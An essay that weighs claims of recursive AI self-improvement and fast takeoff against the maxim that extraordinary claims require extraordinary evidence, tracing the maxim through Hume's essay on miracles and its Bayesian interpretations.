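# How Much Evidence Should Claims of Rapid AI Self-Improvement Require?

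## What is being claimed, and what makes a claim extraordinary?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research, so that AI capability grows at an accelerating rate. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Some researchers expect it to carry AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Critics answer that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim that some writers trace to David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles. Whether the critics are right depends on which claim they are answering and what they mean by "extraordinary".

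The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at intellectual activities, could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes the one-paragraph argument in full. Good left the repetition implicit, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), spells it out: one AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker.

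"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if every machine can build a better one, the improvements may shrink. If each gain is half the size of the last, an endless series of gains adds up to only twice the first. Good's argument also needs what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence yields a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Yudkowsky illustrates why this premise matters with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its chain reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced, on average, by splitting atoms. A chain reaction dies away if that number is below one. At the reactor's 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Nobody has a comparably precise figure for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026)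 describes two ways Good's explosion could fail: new ideas may become harder to find, or self-improvement may run short of something that AI cannot supply, such as computing power.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) states the view more carefully in order to attack it. In his version, the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it causes a break in human history that leaves our fate in the hands of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. Among the hypothesis's defenders, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel take a hundred to a thousand times the human level as their minimum, while Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" makes sense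 and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claim about how their intelligence will grow.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who disagree about "self-improving AI" often have different claims in mind. It helps to give three of them names.

The automation claim is that AI will do most AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define a related claim more precisely, that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slowness to change. The automation of AI research has already advanced considerably. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the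 company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

The acceleration claim is that automation will make progress speed up, and keep speeding up, without more researchers or computing power from outside. Automation does not guarantee this. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that, for this to happen, a one-unit rise in AI capability, on an index from the research group Epoch AI, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain per unit has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. The economists say it has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

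The fast takeoff claim is that AI capability will rise by orders of magnitude within about a year, from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. That would require strong, sustained acceleration. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI does all AI research, returns to research remain at the level estimated from past data, and no other bottleneck appears. Within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. That would be astonishing, but a tenfold increase in pace doesn't measure how many times more intelligent the resulting systems would be.

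The fast takeoff claim entails the acceleration claim, so it cannot be more probable. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* illustrates how quickly belief should fall as the claim grows. The paper estimates about a 60% chance that an explosion driven by better algorithms and data alone would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one. For more than ten years of progress in less than one, the estimate falls by two thirds, to about 20%, even though the people making it take the idea very seriously.

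Writers also use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Chan and colleagues use it for AI compressing years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes the infinite version will literally happen. Refuting that version would not refute the claim that AI could compress years of advances into months or less.

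### How fast is fast?

The best-known speed classes come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises them, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. He starts from an equation in which the rate of improvement equals the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so to reach his prediction he also assumes that effort will surge once the AI supplies most of it and that the difficulty will not surge too.

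How extraordinary a takeoff claim is depends on the shape of the growth it predicts. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. Hyperbolic growth adds a rising percentage, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date. Ord writes both as one equation, in which the rate of change of capability *A* is *kA^r*. Growth is exponential when *r* equals one and hyperbolic when *r* is even slightly higher. The table compares how long a quantity takes to grow a thousandfold under different kinds of growth. Thorstad gives the figures for 2% growth, two-year doublings and Bostrom's hyperbolic model, and the remaining row is simple arithmetic.

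| Growth | First doubling | Thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | almost 350 years |
| Doubling every two years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every 7.5 months | 7.5 months | a little over 6 years |
| Bostrom's hyperbolic model | 7.5 months | 17.9 months |

The last two rows start out at the same speed. In Bostrom's model, the nine doublings after the first take less than eleven months in total, and intelligence becomes infinite at month 18. So the difference between six years and a year and a half comes entirely from the assumption that growth keeps accelerating, which Thorstad disputes. Ord points out that if the rate of change is *A* log *A*, growth outruns every exponential but doesn't reach infinity at any date, so predicting faster-than-exponential growth is different from predicting a singularity.

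It also matters what grows a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues mention that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency doubled about every nine months, without causing a radical break in history. Many recent models of self-improvement track this kind of efficiency. Ord says they describe an explosion of labour (more AI work from the same chips) and do not model the growth of intelligence itself. Something close to a thousandfold gain in efficiency has already happened, though more slowly than claims of rapid self-improvement predict. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what would count as a thousandfold gain in it, and hard to say how improbable such a claim is.

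### Where the slogan comes from

Thorstad heads the first of his reasons for doubt "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", a sentence the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a post on a linguistics mailing list, finds it in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977, and Sagan used it again in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) when discussing claims such as levitation and alien visitors. Two years before the newspaper printed it, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi had written "extraordinary proof" in a letter to a parapsychology journal. He compared a witness who reported seeing two men shaking hands last Saturday with one who reported seeing two men floating in the air. Science will accept the handshake on less evidence, because accepting that men floated would mean rebuilding our picture of nature.

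The idea is much older than either man. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traces it to Benjamin Bayly, who wrote in 1708 that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". By 1810, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had argued that the more extraordinary a fact is, the more it needs strong proofs.

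Both sceptics and believers have used the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Daniel Loxton's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Skepticblog, 2012) collects early versions, many of them from clergymen. One clergyman used it against Quaker prophetesses in 1824. Another, William Gordon, used it to attack Spiritualism in 1856 and then, in 1878, to defend Christian miracles, which in his view supplied the extraordinary proof that revelation required. In 1911 the debunker Joseph Rinn told readers of the *Washington Post* that "wonderful phenomena demand wonderful evidence". That same year a book in favour of spirit photography stated the modern slogan almost word for word, and its author assured readers that the evidence followed. People on opposite sides of a dispute can evidently accept the slogan. It favours one side only once someone specifies how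 extraordinary the claim is and how strong the evidence is.

### Four senses of "extraordinary"

Sagan never defined "extraordinary." David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that this omission has let people apply the word to any idea that goes against majority opinion. People use it in at least four senses.

An extraordinary claim may simply be a surprising one. Truzzi defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, and conceded that what surprises people varies with their experience and background. In this sense, a fast takeoff is extraordinary to some people and not to others, so little follows about how much evidence the claim requires.

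An extraordinary claim may be one about something unprecedented. Deming denies that novelty alone makes a claim extraordinary, and he seems right. Ten million falling stones were no evidence against the aeroplane, since stones have neither engines nor wings. But he goes too far when he adds that past failures count only if the earlier trials were identical in every respect, because no two trials are. A thousand failures with slightly different equipment are still a good reason to doubt the next attempt.

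An extraordinary claim may be one that contradicts a known law of nature, or more exactly the massive and uniform experience behind the law. Deming finds this sense in Hume, whose example is lead hanging unsupported in the air.

An extraordinary claim can also be one that was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence for it. Thorstad adopts this sense in a footnote, defining an extraordinary claim as an implausible one with a low prior probability. Laplace's example was an urn with a million balls, of which one is black. Drawing the black ball is extraordinary even though it breaks no law of nature. Deming objects that scientists rarely know what is in the urn. This is a fair warning that prior probabilities are hard to set, but it isn't a reason to do without them.

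A claim can easily be extraordinary in one of the four senses but not in another. The first Moon landing was unprecedented, but by that morning it was not especially improbable. A fast takeoff would be unprecedented by any account, but that alone does not make it comparable to floating lead or give it a low prior probability. A low prior needs a separate argument, such as the one Thorstad offers.

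### Bayes' rule in odds form

Low prior probability is also the one sense in which the slogan becomes a piece of mathematics. The tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in five makes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds describe how likely the claim is before considering the evidence under discussion, and the posterior odds describe how likely it is afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

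Suppose that one in a thousand coins in a shop's till is counterfeit. A scale flags 95% of counterfeits and 1% of genuine coins. Before a coin is weighed, the prior odds that it is counterfeit are 1 to 999. A flag is 95 times as probable for a counterfeit as for a genuine coin, so the Bayes factor is 95. If the scale flags the coin, the posterior odds are therefore 95 to 999, a probability of just under 9%. Counting coins gives the same answer. Among 100,000 coins, 100 are counterfeit, and the scale flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine coins, so most of the flagged coins are genuine.

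The scale works well. If half the coins in the till had been counterfeit, the same flag would have made the shopkeeper 99% sure. With the original mix of coins, if a second, equally accurate test also flags the coin, the two factors multiply to 9,025 and the probability rises to about 90%. The factors can be multiplied only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, so a second scale with the same faulty spring would add little evidence.

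In this form the slogan is correct and rather modest. A claim becomes more likely true than false when the Bayes factor of the evidence exceeds the prior odds against the claim. Someone who initially gives a fast takeoff one chance in ten needs a factor above 9, and a single flag from the shopkeeper's scale provides more than that. Someone who starts at one in a million needs a factor of about a million.

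## What did Hume argue about miracles?

Hume made his case without odds or Bayes factors. His *Of Miracles* appeared in the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* in 1748, fifteen years before Thomas Bayes's paper on probability. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman quotes a letter in which Hume described how the argument came to him. He was in his twenties and walking in the cloisters of the Jesuit college at La Flèche in France when a Jesuit told him about a miracle in their convent. Hume improvised an argument against believing it. The Jesuit answered that the argument could not be sound, because it would count equally against the miracles of the Gospels. Hume wrote drily that he had accepted this as a sufficient answer.

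Hume modeled his argument on one by the English clergyman John Tillotson, who had attacked the doctrine that Christ is really present in the bread and wine of communion. Belief in the doctrine depends on the testimony of the apostles, handed down over centuries, while we perceive directly that the bread is still bread. Tillotson reasoned that weaker evidence can never destroy stronger evidence. Hume hoped that weighing the evidence for miracles in a similar way would provide "an everlasting check" to superstition.

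### Part 1: weighing a witness against experience

Hume begins with the rule that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". For matters of fact the evidence is always experience, and some experience is more regular than the rest. Someone in Britain who expects better weather in June than in December reasons well but will sometimes be wrong. Where experience is mixed, Hume says to count the cases on each side and subtract the smaller number from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave a doubtful expectation, and a hundred against one leave a fairly strong one. He calls an argument from mixed experience a "probability" and an argument from uniform experience a "proof".

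A proof in this sense is an argument from experience that leaves no room for doubt, such as the argument that all men must die, rather than a piece of logic or mathematics. Earman thinks that, for Hume, long uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of one. He calls this Hume's straight rule, and it would give every miracle a probability of zero before any witness had spoken. The philosopher Peter Millican disagrees in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*. Both men cite a 1761 letter in which Hume calls the proof against a miracle "full and certain when taken alone", but Earman leaves out the end of the sentence, where Hume adds that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. Millican seems to be right, because a proof that can be overcome does not give a probability of one.

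Hume then applies his rule to testimony. He argues that we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. Most people remember tolerably well, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. If experience had not taught us this, we would have no reason to believe anybody. Our trust should therefore vary with the circumstances. It should fall when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, stand to gain, hesitate, or insist too strongly. Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who answered Hume in 1767, thought this account too narrow. In a passage Earman quotes, Price says that a single conversation may convince us of a man's honesty even if we have never checked anything he told us. Hume could reply that we learned to recognise honesty from our experience of other people.

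The strength of testimony depends on the event reported as well as the witness. When the event is of a kind that seldom happens, our experience of witnesses gives us reason to believe the report, but our experience of the world gives us reason to doubt it. Hume concludes that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is, which Earman calls the diminution principle. The Romans had a saying that they would not believe such a story even if Cato told it. Hume calls such events marvellous, and he counts the freezing of water as one for an Indian prince who had never seen frost.

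Hume defines a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". The sudden death of a man who seems healthy is merely unusual, because people have often seen it happen, but a dead man coming back to life is a miracle, because nobody in any age or country has observed it. In *Hume's Theory of the Credibility of Miracles*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1917) illustrates the difference with a lion, which would be extraordinary in the Great Court of Trinity College but a miracle if it entered his rooms through the keyhole.

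In a footnote Hume adds a second definition, which requires that God or some invisible agent cause the violation. By that definition, if such an agent lifts a feather when the wind is slightly too weak to do it, the event is as much a miracle as a house rising into the air. But as Earman points out, the argument of Part 1 doesn't depend on the supernatural cause. Hume argues there that uniform experience supports the law a miracle would break, and that this gives us a proof against the miracle.

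Broad finds a problem with the definition of a miracle. If an event is a miracle only when nothing like it has ever happened, a second resurrection would mean that the first was not a miracle. He also points out that hardly anyone has enough personal experience of death to know that the dead stay dead. We believe it mostly because other people tell us so. Hume's contest between experience and testimony then becomes one between an enormous body of testimony and a small one. The enormous body will nearly always win, but only because there is more of it, which leaves open whether enough testimony for a miracle could ever match it.

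Hume then considers the best possible case for a miracle, in which the witnesses are so good that their testimony, taken alone, would amount to a proof. There is then "proof against proof", and the stronger must win, though with less force than it had before. From this he draws his maxim that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. If someone tells Hume that he saw a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened. He rejects whichever would be the greater miracle. This comparison assumes that we can judge the strength of testimony from the number and character of the witnesses before we look at what they report. Millican questions that assumption in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, and it causes difficulties when the maxim is written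 in terms of probability.

### Part 2: how good is the testimony?

The maxim sets a condition that testimony for a miracle must meet, but it leaves open whether any has. Hume opens Part 2 by saying he was too generous in assuming that such testimony might amount to a proof, and he gives four reasons.

Hume first argues that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses whose good sense and education rule out delusion, and whose integrity and reputation rule out deceit. The witnesses would also have to report an event that happened so publicly, and in so prominent a part of the world, that any fraud was bound to be exposed.

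The next reason is that people love wonders. Surprise is pleasant, so a story may win belief because it is absurd, and even people who do not believe it enjoy passing it on. Hume compares this to gossip in country towns, where two young people of equal rank need only meet twice for the whole neighbourhood to say they will marry. Religion adds stronger motives. A believer may imagine what he reports, or he may know that a story is false and keep telling it for a holy cause. Vanity and self-interest also encourage such reports.

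Hume's third reason is that miracle stories come chiefly from "ignorant and barbarous nations". This claim reflects a good deal of eighteenth-century prejudice, but it also contains a sensible point about how hard some stories are to check. His example is Alexander, a false prophet of Roman times, who started out in Paphlagonia, a remote region where few people could examine his claims. The stories grew as they travelled, and eventually the emperor Marcus Aurelius trusted Alexander's prophecies about a military expedition. Hume thinks the philosophers of Athens would have exposed him at once. He adds that learned people usually ignore a new religion while it is small, and by the time they take an interest, the witnesses and records are gone.

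Finally, Hume argues that a miracle supporting one religion counts against every religion incompatible with it, and so against their miracles too. He compares this to a judge who hears two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time. Broad points out that the argument needs the extra premise that miracles happen only in the true religion. Early Christians did not accept this premise, since they believed in pagan miracles and attributed them to devils.

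Broad nevertheless thought Hume's case against the actual testimony sound. He gave the example of a rumour from the start of the First World War, when many people in England wrongly believed that 80,000 Russian soldiers had passed through the country. There seemed to be many witnesses. The story apparently began when someone read a private telegram telling an egg merchant that 80,000 Russians were on their way, which meant Russian eggs. Earman is less impressed with Hume's warnings about witnesses, which he calls platitudes that all sides in the eighteenth-century debate already accepted. They probably were, but people do not always act on the platitudes they accept.

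Hume's own examples fit poorly with the first of his four reasons. He describes the cures that people reported at the tomb of the Abbé Paris, a member of the Jansenist movement within French Catholicism. Witnesses of good standing attested many of them on the spot, before judges of unquestioned integrity, in a learned age and in one of the most prominent cities in the world. The Jesuits, who were learned and hostile and had the magistrates' support, never managed to refute them. This testimony had nearly all the qualities that Hume said the testimony for any miracle had always lacked. He rejects it solely because of the "absolute impossibility or miraculous nature" of the events, which he says reasonable people will find sufficient, so the quality of the witnesses no longer affects his conclusion.

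At the end of the essay, Hume extends his reasoning to prophecies, by which he means divine revelations of future events. He counts them as miracles because they would exceed the human capacity to foretell events. Predicting from past experience, as when we expect fine weather in June, is the kind of reasoning he defends.

### From "can ever" to "has ever"

In the first edition, Hume denied that testimony to a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" even a probability, let alone a proof. He later changed the wording to "has ever amounted to", so he no longer ruled out such testimony in principle and claimed only that none had succeeded so far.

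Earman dates the change to the 1768 edition and wonders whether Price's criticisms, published the year before, prompted it, though he considers the evidence unclear. The editorial notes to the text he reprints suggest an earlier date, because they record the old wording only for the 1748 and 1751 editions. If the notes are right, Hume had softened the sentence by the next edition, in 1753–54, and Price's book could not have been the reason. The 1748 edition also had a footnote in which Hume allowed that human testimony might prove some miracles, so long as nobody used them to found a religion. He moved it into the main text only after 1768.

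### Eight days of darkness and the return of a queen

That footnote contains two imaginary cases. In one, Hume supposes that authors in all languages agree that total darkness covered the earth for eight days from 1 January 1600. He also supposes that people still tell the story and that travellers bring back exactly the same account from every country. Hume says philosophers should accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

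In the other case, all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on that same 1 January, that her physicians and the whole court saw her before and after her death, and that parliament proclaimed her successor. They also agree that she reappeared after a month in the grave, took back the throne and governed for three more years. Hume would accept all the public events and conclude that somebody had faked the death. He grants that deceiving the world about this would be almost impossible, and that the queen had little or nothing to gain from it, but he still would not have "the least inclination" to believe she had come back to life.

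In the final text, Hume explains the difference between the two cases by saying that many analogies make the decay and dissolution of nature probable, so very extensive and uniform testimony can establish an event that seems to tend that way. But according to the notes in Earman's edition, he added that sentence in 1753–54, so the two cases must have seemed different to him before he wrote it. Religion does not explain the difference, since neither story supports a religion.

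The difference more likely comes from how plausible the rival explanation is. Hume says that "knavery and folly" are common, and a court could conceivably stage a queen's death. It is much harder to think of a fraud or mistake that would make writers in every language, and travellers from every country, agree about eight days of darkness. On this account Hume applies his maxim in both cases, and false testimony would be the greater miracle only for the darkness. Yet he also says he would sooner believe that human knavery and folly had produced the most extraordinary events than accept the queen's resurrection, so it is hard to see what further testimony could persuade him.

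Scholars also disagree about whether the darkness is a miracle. Earman counts it as one because nobody has ever experienced anything like it. Nathan Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, suspects that Hume finds it believable because it breaks no law of nature. Hume's instruction to look for causes and his analogies both support Rockwood's reading. If Rockwood is right, the darkness shows that testimony can establish a great marvel, but Hume refuses to believe the other example, which is the only clear miracle of the two.

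### Could any testimony be enough?

Broad thought Hume was arguing that testimony can never establish a miracle. As he reconstructs the argument, our experience against a miracle is by definition completely uniform, while even honest witnesses who agree with one another have sometimes been wrong. The evidence against the miracle is therefore always stronger, however good the testimony.

Broad considered this a bad argument. If the first report of an exception to a law should not shake our belief in the law, then neither should the second or any later one. Nobody would have a reason to investigate, and some of the most important laws of nature would have remained undiscovered, since the people who find exceptions can seldom explain them. Broad himself thought that evidence could in principle prove a miracle but never has.

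That is close to what Robert Fogelin (2003), in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles*, believes Hume meant. On Fogelin's reading, Part 1 sets the standard that testimony would have to meet, and Part 2 argues that the actual testimony has fallen short, so the argument needs both parts. On Broad's reading, Hume would already have won the argument in Part 1, so it is hard to say why he wrote Part 2. Earman, a strong critic of the essay, also rejects Broad's reading of Part 1, partly because the maxim would have no purpose if no testimony could satisfy it.

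Fogelin goes too far when he says that Hume nowhere asserts that testimony could never be sufficient. That may be true of the final text, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "can ever possibly" in the early editions. Rockwood supports the stronger reading with Hume's example of Queen Elizabeth's reported resurrection and his conclusion that no human testimony can "prove a miracle". But Rockwood leaves out the end of Hume's sentence, "and make it a just foundation for any such system of religion", and in the next paragraph Hume asks readers to notice that limitation.

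The review of Fogelin's *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes a position in between. The reviewer argues that when impeccable testimony conflicts with a law of nature, Hume can allow us to suspend judgment but never to accept the miracle. We may later find a flaw in the testimony, revise the law, or discover that the event fits the law after all, and in none of these cases has a miracle happened. An event either violates a law or does not, the reviewer reasons, so talk of a "greater" miracle can only be rhetoric. But in the 1761 letter that Millican quotes in full, Hume says that proofs differ in strength. If they do, a conflict between two proofs need not end in suspended judgment.

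Fogelin's reading therefore fits Part 1 best, and also fits the later wording of Part 2. It fits less well where Hume discusses religion, because there he recommends a general resolution never to pay attention to the testimony. His reason is that people have told more falsehoods about religious miracles than about any other matter of fact. That claim concerns one class of witnesses, so anyone who wants to dismiss witnesses on another subject in the same way would first have to show that their record is as bad.

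## What does Hume's maxim say in terms of probability?

Hume evidently uses "more miraculous" in his maxim to mean less probable, but he never says which two probabilities he is comparing. Readers have tried to work this out since the 1760s, and some of their formulas lead to opposite conclusions about whether to believe the same witness.

### When a report makes an event more likely than not

Let M be an event and t the fact that a witness has testified to it. Pr(M) is the probability of the event before the witness testifies, and Pr(M given t) is its probability afterwards. Both probabilities take into account everything else we know, including our experience of the laws of nature.

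There are two ways for the testimony to come about. Either M happens and the witness reports it, which has the probability Pr(M) × Pr(t given M), or M does not happen and the witness reports it anyway, which has the probability Pr(not-M) × Pr(t given not-M). Once the witness has spoken, one of these must be what occurred. So M is more likely than not exactly when a true report was more probable than a false one:

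Pr(M) × Pr(t given M) > Pr(not-M) × Pr(t given not-M)

We can call this the credibility condition. By Bayes' rule, dividing its left side by Pr(t) gives Pr(M given t), and dividing its right side by Pr(t) gives Pr(not-M given t). The condition therefore holds exactly when M is more probable than not-M given t. Rearranged, it is the familiar requirement that the Bayes factor exceed the prior odds against M.

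Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, applies this to a religious miracle with a prior probability of one in 100 million. A believer who saw such a thing would almost certainly tell people, so Pr(t given M) is close to one, as is Pr(not-M). Her testimony is therefore enough only if the chance that she would report the miracle when none had happened is below one in 100 million. Given the religious motives that Hume lists, the real chance is surely much higher.

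Earman finds an appealing core of common sense in this version of Hume's argument, but he points out that the probability calculus does not supply the probabilities to put into it. A Christian who thinks the apostles were extremely unlikely to report a resurrection falsely can assign a lower probability to a false report and reach the opposite conclusion without making a mathematical mistake.

All this assumes that "establish a miracle" means making it more likely than not. If Hume meant making it certain, the chance of a false report would have to be zero. Earman doubts that a demand for certainty would have impressed Hume's opponents, many of whom were content with reasonable belief.

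### Five translations of the maxim

Price offered a translation in his 1767 reply to Hume. The mathematician Charles Babbage listed several in 1838, and Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel proposed another in 1991. The table compares five formulas with the credibility condition. The third column shows whether the formula is necessary for the testimony to make M more likely than not, and the last column shows whether it is sufficient.

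| Reading | Formula | Must it hold? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Pr(M) > Pr(not-M given t) | No | Yes, if M was initially improbable |
| Babbage | Pr(M) > Pr(t given not-M) | Very nearly, if M was very improbable | No |
| Gillies and Sobel | Pr(M) > Pr(not-M and t) | Yes | No |
| Earman | Pr(M given t) > Pr(not-M given t) | Yes | Yes |
| Millican | Pr(M) > chance that testimony of this kind is false | Yes, if that chance is the same whatever the witness reports | Yes, on the same assumption |

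Price thought he had a counterexample to Hume's maxim. He imagined testimony that is right ten times for every time it is wrong, and inferred that any event it reports has a probability of 10/11. Suppose the event had one chance in a million beforehand. One in a million is much less than 1/11, so under the maxim as Price read it, we should not believe the report, even though by his inference the event very probably happened.

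This formula sets an absurd standard because it compares a probability from before the testimony with one from after it. We could not believe in a one-in-a-million event until the testimony had made it more than 99.9999% probable. A charitable reader should hesitate to attribute that standard to Hume. Price's own arithmetic is also doubtful. If a witness is wrong once in eleven statements, the events he reports do not all have a probability of 10/11, because the probability of each event also depends on how likely he would be to report it if it had not happened.

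Gillies and Sobel come closer, because their right side, Pr(not-M and t), is the same as in the credibility condition, the probability of a false report. But their left side is Pr(M) without the factor Pr(t given M). That factor is never greater than one, so leaving it out makes the test easier to pass. All testimony that makes M credible will pass, and so will some worthless testimony.

*'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles* (Millican, 1993) illustrates this with a fraud called Psychic Sam, who advertises a prediction for each week's lottery. Someone buys the last of 3,247 tickets sold, out of 9,999 available, and Sam happens to predict that ticket's number. The ticket had one chance in 3,247 of winning. Sam had about one chance in 9,999 of naming it, so the probability that he would name it and be wrong was smaller still. The formula is satisfied, yet the prediction does not improve the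 ticket's chances, because Sam was equally likely to name it whether or not it would win.

Hume seems to have thought that his maxim gave a sufficient condition. He says that if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event, the witness can claim his belief "then, and not till then". Gillies and Sobel's formula also depends on how likely the witness was to say anything at all, which Hume shows no interest in. Sobel also noticed that once we know the witness has spoken, Pr(t) is one and the formula becomes almost a tautology. He therefore suggested using the probabilities from just before we learned of the testimony, but Millican found no basis for this in Hume's text.

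Earman proposes conditioning both probabilities on the testimony, because Hume is discussing cases where we know that the witness has testified. The maxim then means that testimony makes a miracle credible only if the miracle is more probable than not given the testimony, which is undeniable but useless. George Campbell, a Scottish minister who replied to Hume in 1762, had already called the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant".

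Earman had defended the same formula in 1993. He thought it a virtue that the formula made the maxim a platitude, since Hume had described it as a general maxim. But seven years later he used the platitude as part of his case that Hume's essay was an abject failure. Hume also called the maxim "worthy of our attention", so he presumably believed that readers could learn something from it. Another reading would be better if it fit the text and gave the maxim some content.

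### Is the maxim about kinds of testimony?

Millican thinks everyone else has overlooked the phrase "of such a kind" in Hume's maxim, which requires testimony to be of such a kind that its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Just before stating the maxim, Hume sorts testimony by the quality of its witnesses, and he weighs its strength, "considered apart and in itself", against the proof from the laws of nature. Earman's formula leaves no such comparison to make, because both of its probabilities already take all the evidence into account.

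On Millican's reading, each kind of testimony has a typical probability of being false, which he calls *f*, and this probability is the same whatever the witness reports. The event has a probability *m* before anyone testifies to it. A true report of the event then has the probability *m*(1 − *f*), and a false one has the probability (1 − *m*)*f*. The testimony makes the event more likely than not when

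*m*(1 − *f*) > (1 − *m*)*f*

Multiplying out gives *m* − *mf* > *f* − *mf*, and adding *mf* to both sides leaves *m* > *f*. The probability of the event must exceed the probability that testimony of that kind is false, which is very nearly what Hume wrote. This condition is not a tautology, since we could learn *f* from a witness's record and *m* from our experience of the world before hearing the report.

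Millican shows with a medical example that the rule can be useful. A genetic condition affects one person in a million. A test for it is correct 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who do not. Fred, who has no other reason to think he is affected, tests positive. How worried should he be?

Millican tried the question on students and others, who overwhelmingly thought Fred had good reason to be frightened and typically put his chance of having the condition at 99.9%. The actual figure is about 0.1%. If a billion people took the test, 1,000 would have the condition, and 999 of those would test positive. One in a thousand of the 999,999,000 people without it would also test positive, producing 999,999 false alarms. So only 999 of the 1,000,998 positive results would be correct, or one in 1,002.

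The reasoning is the same as for the counterfeit coins, though the numbers are more extreme. People who answer 99.9% have considered how reliable the test is but forgotten how rare the condition is. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is how common something is before we look at the particular case. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the error famous in the 1970s, and Millican credits Hume with anticipating them. Fred could have avoided this mistake by applying Hume's maxim, because a mistaken test is a thousand times more common than the condition. The maxim also correctly implies that a positive result would make the condition more likely than not if it affected more than one person in a thousand.

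Fred should ask whether this kind of test goes wrong more often than people have the condition. If he instead asks whether, given his result, the test is more likely to be wrong than right, he is using Earman's formula, which he can't apply until he knows the answer. Millican first used the example in 1993, when he was defending much the same formula as Earman, to show that a near-tautology could still be a helpful reminder. But the question he gave Fred was about the kind of test, so the example already supported the reading he adopted later better than it supported the formula he was defending.

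The example also makes sense of the rest of the maxim, which says that even when the testimony is the stronger argument, we must deduct the weaker one from it and believe only in proportion to what remains. Earman calls this double counting, because if the testimony has already made the miracle 70% probable, we have weighed everything and there is nothing left to deduct. His complaint is fair if both sides of the maxim are final probabilities. But if they are separate arguments that we have yet to combine, we do need to deduct one from the other. Fred's result is 999 times as probable if he has the condition as if he does not, while the prior odds are 999,999 to 1 against it. We make the deduction by dividing the prior odds by 999, which leaves odds of 1,001 to 1 against.

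If we measure an argument's strength on a logarithmic scale, roughly by counting zeros, division becomes subtraction. For example, three zeros in favour and six against leave roughly three against. Hume did not have this scale in mind, and his subtraction of fifty cases from a hundred is cruder. Still, his idea that opposing arguments partly cancel each other is sounder than his arithmetic, and it fits Millican's reading much better than Earman's.

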